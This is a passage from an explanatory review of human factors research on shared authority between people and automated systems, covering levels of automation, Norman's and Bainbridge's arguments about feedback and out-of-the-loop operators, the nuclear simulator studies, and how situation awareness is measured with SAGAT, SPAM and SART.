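# Feedback, situation awareness and the acceptability of shared authority between people and automation

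## What is shared authority, and what does it mean to accept it?

Shared authority is an arrangement in which a person and an automated system both have the power to decide or act on the same task, either together or by turns. Airline pilots have shared authority with autopilots for decades. Drivers now share it with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and power station operators share it with control systems that start and stop equipment. Most research on these arrangements belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field have long tried to explain why people welcome some automated systems and resent or switch off others. One possible explanation is how much authority the machine holds. Another is how little feedback people get about what the machine is doing, which the psychologist Donald Norman blamed in 1990 for much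 of the trouble with automation.

An airliner is cruising over the sea while its autopilot follows a stored route. Either the autopilot or the pilot can turn the aircraft, and it banks left. The *level of automation* is how much of the flying the autopilot does and how many of the decisions it makes. *Automation feedback* is whatever the cockpit shows about the turn, such as that the autopilot commanded it, the reason for it and the next heading. *Transparency* is the design principle that people should be able to see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A pilot who notices the bank, understands it and knows when the aircraft will straighten out has *situation awareness*. A pilot who has lost track of the flight, and would be slow to notice a fault or take over, is *out of the loop*.

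*Acceptability* is how favourably the pilot judges the autopilot, and *trust* is the pilot's expectation that it will do its job. *Reliance* is whether the pilot leaves it running, overrides it or switches it off, while *reliability* is how often the autopilot is right. *Sense of agency* is psychologists' term for whether the pilot feels like the one who is flying.

### Authority, control, ability and responsibility

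In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011) distinguish control from authority, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Control is influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controlling party prefers, which normally takes a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting. Ability is having the skill or means to do that, including time, tools and other people. Authority is what an actor may and may not do, which the designer usually settles in advance. Responsibility is a duty that someone gives an actor beforehand and for which others hold the actor to account afterwards. The responsibility a person feels can differ from the responsibility by which others judge them.

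Their example of a captain and co-pilot shows that control, authority, ability and responsibility need not all rest with the same person. Only one of them flies at any moment, and that pilot has control. The captain may take over at any time, even when the co-pilot is better at the manoeuvre, so the captain has the greater authority whoever is flying. They hand over with fixed phrases so that both know who has control. If an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain will usually take part of the blame.

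The captain's right to take over is what Flemisch and colleagues call "change authority", the power to alter who controls how much. They distinguish it from "control authority", which is permission to carry out a given share of the control. A claim about how much authority a machine has is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind. An autopilot may do nearly all the flying but have no power to stop the pilot from taking back control. An emergency brake may do nothing for years, then activate for one second in a way the driver cannot override.

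HAVEit, a European project that built highly automated prototype cars, used both kinds. In normal driving, the automation could suggest a change of mode, but only the driver could make it. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the automation could take over on its own. The driver could still take back control, because the law required that drivers always be able to override. Flemisch and colleagues admit that this override breaks their own rule that nobody should have more authority than ability. They also hold that nobody should have more responsibility than authority. Their extreme example of breaking this second rule is a machine that does the entire task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

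Trouble also arises when the driver and the car's software differ on who is in control. If the driver believes the car is steering while the software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers, which is called a control deficit. If the driver believes he or she is in control and the software registers the car as in control, both steer, which is called a control surplus. A deficit can lead to a crash. According to Flemisch and colleagues, a surplus in highly automated driving mainly makes the driver accept the system less, and giving the driver more of the control resolves it fairly easily. Acceptance falls partly because the machine pushes hard on the controls and partly because the driver or the software is wrong about who is in control, so even this simple case involves both authority and information.

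### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a machine *share* control when they act on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it when one hands the task to the other. Muslim and Itoh (2018), in *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, take this distinction from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and apply it to cars. In sharing, the machine can extend what the driver does, as power steering does. It can also guide the driver, as when a lane-keeping system applies a gentle torque to the steering wheel that the driver can overpower. Or the two can divide the task, as when cruise control manages the speed while the driver steers.

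The effects of trading control depend a good deal on who starts the exchange. A collision-avoidance system shares control when it adds force to a driver's weak braking. If the driver fails to respond and the system takes over the brakes and steering, it has traded control on its own initiative, and the driver may be unable to override it until the danger is past. Muslim and Itoh judge that well-designed traded control can prevent human error better than shared control. But traded control also lets drivers drift out of the loop, and an automatic action they did not expect can surprise them and damage their trust.

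Muslim and Itoh cite a 2014 comparison by Itoh and Inagaki of two ways to protect a driver who starts to change lanes without realising that another car is alongside. With "soft protection", the steering wheel stiffens, though a determined driver can still turn it. With "hard protection", the system briefly overrides the driver's steering. Hard protection was more effective at keeping drivers safe, but drivers accepted soft protection more. Muslim and Itoh suggest that the difference may come from who has final authority. That is plausible, but the stiffening wheel also warns drivers through their hands before anything irreversible happens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authority.

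### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for a machine's authority has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table separates what the computer does at each level from what the person learns about it.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person learns |
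|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The suggestion, before the action |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The plan, before the action |
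| 7 | Acts without asking | A report afterwards, always |
| 8 | Acts without asking | A report afterwards, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts without asking | A report afterwards, if the computer decides to give one |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | No report provided for |

Levels 7, 8 and 9 have the same entry in the middle column. The computer is equally free to act at all three, and they differ only in what people find out. Inagaki and colleagues later added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving people a chance to veto it. Level 7 differs from this only in that the computer tells people after it acts. The upper part of the scale therefore largely measures how much people are told, although most readers take the scale as a measure of authority.

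If volunteers in an experiment prefer level 5 to level 9, they may be objecting to the loss of their power to approve actions or to the lack of feedback, and the result cannot separate the two. A comparison of level 7 with level 9 is a study of feedback, even if the paper's title doesn't mention feedback.

The ladder also doesn't specify whether the person can take control back. Muslim and Itoh illustrate this with two systems that act without the driver's approval: a cruise control that switches itself on above a certain speed when there is a car ahead to follow, and a brake that applies itself just before a collision. The driver can override the cruise control but may be unable to override the brake. Like the ladder, the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE, from fully manual to fully automatic, describe control authority but include little about change authority.

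Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension: the kind of work the machine takes over. They divided a task into four stages, and a machine can do much or little at each. Muslim and Itoh illustrate them with equipment for cars:

- **Information acquisition:** a night-vision camera extends what the driver can see.
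- **Information analysis:** a detection system draws the driver's attention to a pedestrian in the car's path.
- **Decision and action selection:** a warning of an imminent collision prompts the driver to pick the right response.
- **Action implementation:** the car brakes or steers by itself.

A car with excellent night vision and no automatic braking is therefore highly automated at one stage and manual at another, which a single number from one to ten cannot express. The stages also help to distinguish information about the road, such as a night-vision display, from information about the automation, such as a message that fog is blocking the camera. Only the second counts as automation feedback.

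### Situation awareness

Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who used to fly the aircraft now watches a machine fly it, and may know less about the flight as a result. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness.

The standard definition of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Pew adopts this definition in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness* because it fits a power plant as well as an aircraft. Pew mentions an autopilot disengaging, expected or not, as a change large enough to create a new situation for the crew. At level 1, the pilot notices that the autopilot light is out and the heading is changing.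 At level 2, the pilot understands that the autopilot has disconnected and nobody is holding the course. At level 3, the pilot predicts that the aircraft will cross into another flight path within minutes unless somebody acts.

People can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Pew describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who took off without setting the flaps, after air traffic control had interrupted their checklist. They perceived that the aircraft was handling badly but did not comprehend why. They had just received an alert for windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they blamed windshear and responded accordingly, and the aircraft crashed.

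Pew also proposes judging a crew's awareness against what people with ordinary human limits could achieve with well-designed displays. This standard is lower than perfect awareness because, although experts working at leisure can list everything a perfectly informed crew would know, no crew could have gathered all of it in the time. To measure the awareness a crew actually achieves, researchers either pause the task and ask factual questions, a method known as SAGAT, or have people rate their own awareness, as with SART.

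When people share authority with a machine, the situation they need to be aware of includes the machine. Flemisch and colleagues use the term "control situation awareness" for a correct understanding of who is in control. A driver can lack this understanding even while knowing exactly where every nearby car is.

### Acceptability, trust and reliance

Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard (1997), in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics*, treat acceptance as an attitude, a tendency to respond favourably or unfavourably to a system. Trust is narrower, since it concerns only whether the system will do its job. A driver can trust a speed limiter to work and detest it for that reason. Reliance is behaviour, and drivers can rely on a system too much or too little. In Muslim and Itoh's example, drivers misuse adaptive cruise control, which follows the car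 ahead, when they expect it to respond to a stationary vehicle even though it was not built to. Leaving lane-keeping assistance off where it would have helped is disuse.

People can also like a system without being able to leave everything to it. *Pleasure in using adaptive cruise control*, by de Winter, Gorter and colleagues, summarises earlier surveys which found that drivers generally regard adaptive cruise control as pleasant but have to intervene when it reaches its limits.

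Van der Laan and colleagues' questionnaire is commonly used to measure acceptability in transport research. People rate a system on nine five-point scales, each running between two opposites, such as useful and useless or nice and annoying. Each item is scored from −2 to +2, with zero as neutral. The average of five items gives a usefulness score, and the average of the other four gives a satisfaction score. Van der Laan and colleagues recommend giving the questionnaire both before and after people use the system, to show how their ratings change.

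After a month with an emergency brake, a driver might score the five usefulness items 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, which averages 1.4, and the four satisfaction items −1, −1, 0 and −2, which averages −1. This driver finds the brake useful but dislikes having it. A milder version of this pattern is common. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021), in *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, examined 128 publications that used the scale, with 6,058 participants in total. In 318 of 424 pairs of averages, usefulness was higher than satisfaction.

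It is less certain that the scale measures two separate things. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. Zoellick and colleagues found ten such analyses of the scale, and only two reproduced the original split. Several produced a single factor. People who find a system useful also tend to find it pleasant, with correlations mostly above 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. This is compatible with the gap in the averages, because people can rank systems the same way on both scores and still give lower marks for pleasantness. But it makes the overall score safer to compare, and a study that reports an effect on satisfaction alone deserves some suspicion.

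Few data link acceptability to trust and reliance. Only 14 of the 128 publications reported how the scale correlates with any other measure. Rated usefulness correlated with trust at 0.43 in a study of automated driving by de Waard and colleagues and at 0.73 in a study of driver distraction by Donmez and colleagues, each with fewer than 30 participants. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 387 people about driver assistance and found that acceptance correlated at 0.89 with the intention to use it. When S. L. Jamson compared 18 drivers' acceptance ratings with their actual use of a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.52. The contrast between intention and use is only suggestive, because the systems differed and Jamson's sample was tiny, but it is a reason to distinguish what people say about a system from whether they leave it on.

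## Is the problem too much automation or too little feedback?

By the late 1980s, people who studied accidents in aviation and industry often blamed "overautomation". They argued that machines had taken over so much of the work that the crews supervising them could not step in when something failed. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; published as a journal article in 1990), Norman agreed that crews were losing track of their aircraft, but he thought this was because the automation, which did its routine work well, gave them too little feedback about it.

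### Three flights and a thought experiment

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled, dived 31,500 feet and was badly damaged before they regained control.

Another crew had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed one fuel tank draining, although all three engines were drawing from a different tank. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from a cabin window, then saw that the control wheel was tilted to the right. The autopilot had been holding it there to balance the aircraft while fuel leaked from the wing. By the time the crew discovered the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

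Norman's remaining case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed in 1979 while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, and the captain had not replied. Because the captain hardly ever replied, the first officer did not realise that this time the captain was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

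Norman then imagines one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer to fly by hand. A first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. The autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Since both captains are equally out of the control loop, Norman concludes that the problem is the lack of feedback.

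This comparison is only a thought experiment, though Norman was planning a real one. The Cape Cod crash is also weaker support than Norman suggests. Automation played no part in it, but the first officer was still watching someone else fly, so anyone who believes that watching is the problem would also expect a slow reaction.

Norman also had to explain why the crews missed the autopilots' corrections, which anyone in the cockpit could have seen because the autopilots worked by turning the pilots' own control wheels. In an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a 727 simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the accident report. Norman therefore uses "feedback" to mean something that draws attention to a change, as a colleague's comment does. Alarms do this badly, because each one goes off at a single threshold and a cockpit full of them is confusing.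 Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive remarks of the kind that experienced crews exchange, but admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that made them and that existing attempts "tend to irritate as much as they inform".

Norman considers automation of intermediate intelligence the dangerous kind. The 747's autopilot could hold the aircraft steady against a failing engine, which hid the failure, but it could not detect that its corrections were growing and alert the crew. With a simpler device, the pilots would have been flying the aircraft themselves and would have felt the engine fail. A more intelligent device would have reported the growing corrections. Norman concedes that any competent programmer could write a check for this particular fault, but the next fault will involve a different system, and catching faults in general takes a machine that can interpret the behavior of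 the whole aircraft. The remedy for "overautomation" may therefore be more automation, which designers rarely add because the autopilot can work without giving the crew any feedback.

If engineers left the 747's autopilot with the same authority but added a message that it was correcting much more than when the crew engaged it, Norman's view predicts that the crew would notice the fault earlier, understand the state of the aircraft better and recover more easily. The harm from a given level of automation should shrink as feedback improves. Norman does not deny that less automation would help too, but on his view it would help because people who do a task themselves get feedback from doing it. This makes the theory difficult to test by varying the level of automation alone, since feedback usually changes along with it.

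### What people lose when they only watch

The rival view is that taking people out of a task makes them worse at supervising it, however good the feedback. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation*, before Norman's paper. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest. This usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, which are both hardest for people who do nothing else.

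Some of the loss is in skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Operators who have spent years only monitoring gradually lose this skill. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether an odd reading means a fault or their own clumsy control. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has gone wrong.

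They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions, not just a list of readings. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has none of this and must act on minimal information.

Monitoring fails because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions, since designers often install it because it can weigh more factors, and do so faster, than a person can.

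Like Norman, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects. She recommended that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements, which is much like the message Norman wanted from the 747's autopilot. But they disagree about how much such a message would help. It would alert the crew sooner, but it would not give them recent practice at flying by hand or guarantee that they had been thinking about the engines. Bainbridge even suspected that operators might learn little about a plant from an excellent display, because people remember best what they have had to work out, and such a display would let them absorb information without thinking.

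Researchers later grouped these difficulties under the name "out-of-the-loop performance". Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply the term to people who watch for a critical event or decide whether to intervene, and also to those who accept or reject what a computer does. By this definition, a person whose only role is to approve the machine's proposals is out of the loop, even with a veto. Kaber and Endsley favoured intermediate levels of automation, which divide the work so that people keep an active part in it. This does not contradict Norman's warning about intermediate intelligence, which concerned how capable the machine is rather than how much of the task it has.

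Norman later moved some way towards Bainbridge. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk on self-driving cars, Norman accepted that even highly trained people cannot monitor for long periods and then take effective control quickly. Pilots six miles up may have minutes to work out a problem, but a driver has only a second or two, and a car at 60 miles per hour covers roughly 90 feet each second. Norman still wanted the car to give feedback about its own state, especially when it was nearing the limits of its ability. But he now also wanted drivers to keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the machine handled the precise steering and braking.

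### Does more automation cost performance and awareness?

If Bainbridge is right, people should do worse after a failure when the machine has been doing more of the task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with 30 people on a simulated control task. They split the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out. They then varied whether the person, the computer or both performed each function. The automation failed several times, and the participants had to recover.

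Performance improved most when the automation carried out actions and everything worked, but people then recovered less well when it failed, as Bainbridge would expect. Automating the selection of options improved performance only slightly, but it lowered workload and raised situation awareness. Participants may have used the spare attention to follow the task. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Sharing a function therefore did not guarantee a good result, and people could hand over a decision without losing their grasp of the situation.

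One experiment with 30 people is not enough to answer the question, and other experiments gave conflicting results. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the task, or if it covered later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They expected more automation to help while it worked but do more harm when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) compare this trade-off to felling trees ("the higher the trees are, the harder they fall") in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

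Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by each outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings match, −1 when they are exactly reversed and zero when they are unrelated. The table gives the average across experiments.

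| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Automation's benefit to routine performance is much better established than its harm to awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. The researchers also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of lost awareness, so some of the awareness result may reflect performance instead.

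The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. At least two of the six did not measure performance after a failure, so the second correlation is based on very few results. Still, it gives some support to Bainbridge's argument. An aid that only analyses a situation leaves people to decide what to do, and working out that decision may keep them ready to take over.

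Norman could reply that making decisions is a source of feedback, and that these experiments removed that feedback without replacing it. The meta-analysis cannot rule this out. The researchers found no relationship between clearer displays of the automated process and a reduced trade-off, but with so few experiments they were reluctant to conclude that displays make no difference. The two views are also compatible. Slides on a NASA training site, which draw on the same meta-analysis, present larger problems after a failure as a drawback of more automation, and transparency as a way to reduce it.

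### Licensed operators in realistic simulators

Most of the volunteers in the meta-analysis were students who had just learned a laboratory task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear power stations, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. One of the four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of those found that it changed with the degree of automation. Routine performance improved in a study of airline pilots, worsened in the study of military personnel and did not change in the other two.

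These results are a reason to doubt the trade-off, but weak evidence that it is absent. Counting every non-significant difference as a tie makes an experiment that was too small to detect an effect look like evidence of no effect, and the study of military personnel had only six participants.

Better evidence comes from simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear control room. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four such studies. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and had process experts examine 17 probable episodes, but concluded that performance had not declined as expected. The study used only a high level of automation, so it cannot show how operators would have performed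 with less. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) report the most direct test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews followed operating procedures with a computerised aid that automated the steps to four degrees. During each scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system stuck open. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose as automation increased. This effect was large and the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

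Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. Their most serious objection is that the failed valve belonged to the plant, while the computerised aid kept working throughout. A more automated aid might well help people to manage a fault in the plant, but this would not show what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. They also disputed the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' judgements of how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Other methods, such as SAGAT, test knowledge of the actual state. The experiment also had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off.

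In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To deal with the small sample, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no effect on response times or task performance. They also thought the complaint about their awareness measure was unfair, since the meta-analysis itself used errors as indirect evidence of lost awareness. The larger sample is a good answer to the objection about statistical power, but not to the one about the valve, because the added data still cannot show what crews do when a highly automated aid fails.

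The stuck valve is arguably still relevant. The 747's autopilot did not break down either. It worked as designed and reached its limit because an engine had failed, just as the procedure aid in the nuclear experiment could not go on to its next step because the valve had stuck. Crews in real plants and aircraft have to cope with such situations as well as with outright failures of the automation. But the valve stuck in every scenario, so the crews in the experiment may have been expecting trouble, unlike the crew of the 747.

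The exchange had begun with David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment. As Jamieson and Skraaning recount, Kaber conceded that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, and that models built on human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels, because designers find them useful and have no better alternative. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) argued for describing how people actually respond to different levels and using those descriptions to build more detailed frameworks. Kaber gave a more detailed version of SAE's levels for automated vehicles as an example.

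Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would rescue the concept of levels of automation, which had predicted so little after 65 years. They cited several airlines that had written fixed levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order from less to more automated. In one of their own studies, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to score six nuclear scenarios by level of automation, using records of what each automatic device had done, and found that almost any ranking was possible depending on the formula. This objection is more fundamental than a failed replication, because a rule about the effects of more automation is of little use to designers if nobody can say which of two real control rooms is more automated.

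But professional experience does not always remove the trade-off. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte tested a planning aid with military pilots in a helicopter simulator. The pilots had to fit other users' requests for unmanned aircraft into their own mission plans, with different levels of automated help. More automation improved their performance but reduced their situation awareness. Since these professionals lost awareness in a realistic setting, it is hard to attribute the nuclear results to expertise alone. The type of task and the measure of awareness are equally plausible explanations.

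Nearly all of this research measures performance, workload and awareness rather than acceptance. In the nuclear experiment with four degrees of automation, operators' measured awareness improved with more automation, but they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop. Even these ratings do not measure acceptance, since a person can find a system difficult and still want it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where night-shift operators rejected the automation outright, switching the process to manual unless managers were present. Bainbridge connected this with the importance people attach to their skills, and with how boring and responsible a job becomes when it is reduced to monitoring. Experiments on performance and awareness cannot show whether better feedback would have persuaded those operators to leave the automation on.

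## How is situation awareness measured?

The dispute over the nuclear simulator experiments was partly about measurement. Nobody can observe awareness directly, so researchers infer it from people's answers to factual questions, their ratings of their own awareness, or where they look and how their bodies respond. These methods often give different results for the same person, so a claim that feedback improves awareness means little unless readers know how the researchers measured it.

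### Pausing the task

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers stop a simulation without warning and blank the displays. The participant answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the simulation resumes.

The questions usually come from a goal-directed task analysis. As Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, researchers interview experts about an operator's goals, the decisions they involve, and what the operator must perceive, comprehend and project to make those decisions. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, give examples from a simulated flying task in which participants pump fuel between tanks. (This Endsley is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.)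 A perception question might ask whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might ask whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which depends on every pump connected to it. A projection question might ask whether the tank will drop below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds.

Researchers then compare the answers with the simulation's records, or with the judgement of experts who can see everything, and calculate the percentage correct. It is best to score each level separately, because a total score can hide a loss at one level. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which full automation reduced comprehension in particular, compared with partial automation or none.

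Scores also need to allow for guessing and difficulty. Smith and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, so a participant who knew nothing would still get about half right. They adjusted the score for each answer by subtracting the proportion of participants who had answered that question correctly. If 90% got a question right, a correct answer scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored −0.9.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends pausing the task at least two or three times per scenario, at random times three to six minutes apart. Each pause should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Studies often depart from this advice. For example, Smith and colleagues paused the task roughly every two minutes and asked 18 questions each time.

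One objection to SAGAT is that the pauses disrupt the task. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which compares SAGAT with its main rival, includes 11 studies that checked for this. None found that pausing harmed performance or raised workload. But pauses could change awareness without changing performance. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions act as cues. An operator asked about pump 3 may recall something that was not in mind before, and may watch the pump more closely afterwards. Random timing and a large stock of questions (Smith and colleagues had 91) make it harder for operators to prepare, but they cannot rule out cueing. SAGAT also cannot be used in real flight, because the aircraft cannot be paused.

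Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory. The displays are blank during the questions, so an operator who never memorises a pressure reading because it is always on the screen will get that question wrong. Endsley's meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. This is good evidence that people with better memories do not simply score higher, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that competent operators may choose to look some facts up when they need them rather than memorise them.

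### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem by leaving the displays on and the task running. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the participant accepts it when ready. An air traffic controller might hear, "Which of these two aircraft will reach the airport first?" The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A controller who has the answer in mind replies at once, one who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who has lost track of the traffic has to search for the answer. SPAM therefore counts knowing where to find information as part of awareness.

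A slow answer to a SPAM question may reflect a heavy workload rather than poor awareness, since Endsley found that SPAM scores correlated with workload. Participants can also postpone a question until they are less busy, in which case the researcher learns little about the busiest moments, when awareness is most likely to fail. SPAM may also be more disruptive than SAGAT, even though it never stops the task. Six of the 15 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found it. As with SAGAT, the questions can draw participants' attention to things they had been ignoring, but with SPAM they can look at those things immediately.

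### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs neither a pause nor questions written for the task. People usually complete it afterwards. The version that Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) used in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* has ten items, each rated from 1 (low) to 7 (high), in three groups:

- **Demand (D)** on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
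- **Supply (S)** of attention: how alert the person was, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- **Understanding (U):** how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was.

The score is the understanding total minus the amount by which demand exceeds supply:

SART = U − (D − S)

With these ten items, the SART score can range from −14 to 46. The formula assumes that awareness suffers when a situation requires more attention than the person can give it. This theory is reasonable, but it builds workload into the score. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. SART cannot provide independent evidence of this relationship, because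 a rise in demand automatically lowers the score.

This matters for automation research. If a machine takes over part of a job and the operator's demand ratings drop from a total of 15 to 7, the SART score rises by eight points even if the operator knows no more than before.

People rating their own situation awareness can't report what they have missed. They may also judge their awareness by how the task turned out, and so rate it highly after a lucky success. But people can sometimes judge their own knowledge well. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, McAnally, Morris and Best (2017) asked novices to spot changes on a tactical display and then estimate the probability that they had been right. In the first experiment, these estimates matched actual performance reasonably well. SART requires a harder judgement, because people rate their awareness over a whole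 task after it ends, rather than their confidence in a particular answer.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator supervises an automatic controller that keeps a tank of cooling water at a steady level. The tank has a slow leak, so the controller has been opening the inlet valve further and further. The level has not changed, and the shift feels calm to the operator.

The researchers pause the simulation and ask 12 questions, four each on perception, comprehension and projection, with four possible answers to each. The operator gets all four perception questions right, giving the correct water level, pressure and pump settings and saying that the valve is mostly open. On comprehension, the operator gets two right but wrongly thinks the valve is open because demand for cooling has risen. On projection, the operator gets none right and predicts that the water level will stay steady for the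 next hour. The SAGAT total is six out of 12, or 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Afterwards the operator fills in SART. The demand ratings are 2, 3 and 2 (total 7), the supply ratings are 5, 6, 5 and 6 (total 22), and the understanding ratings are 6, 6 and 6 (total 18). The score is 18 − (7 − 22) = 33, which is well towards the top of the scale.

Both results can be accurate. The operator lacked half the knowledge that the questions tested, including the most important fact, but found the shift undemanding, had attention to spare and felt well informed. The SAGAT answers suggest that this operator would be unprepared when the valve reached its limit. A researcher with only the SART score would miss this and conclude that the arrangement was working well. The SART ratings help to explain why the operator felt no need to check for a problem, which the SAGAT total alone would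 not reveal.

Wattearachchi and colleagues found a partial parallel in an experiment with 31 people, who used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots search for a target by marking hazards that the robots could not detect. Each person did three versions of the task, with different patterns of hazard, and then repeated them. The researchers paused each task twice for 14 SAGAT questions and gave SART at the end. On the second attempt, participants rated their understanding higher in two of the three versions, mainly because the situation felt more familiar. Their overall SAGAT and SART scores did not change significantly, so the gap between self-ratings and SAGAT scores appeared only in the part of SART that concerns understanding.

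### What the meta-analyses found

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies compared SAGAT with SPAM by counting how often each detected a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, for example between two displays or between experts and novices. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the prescribed procedure and had large enough samples. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

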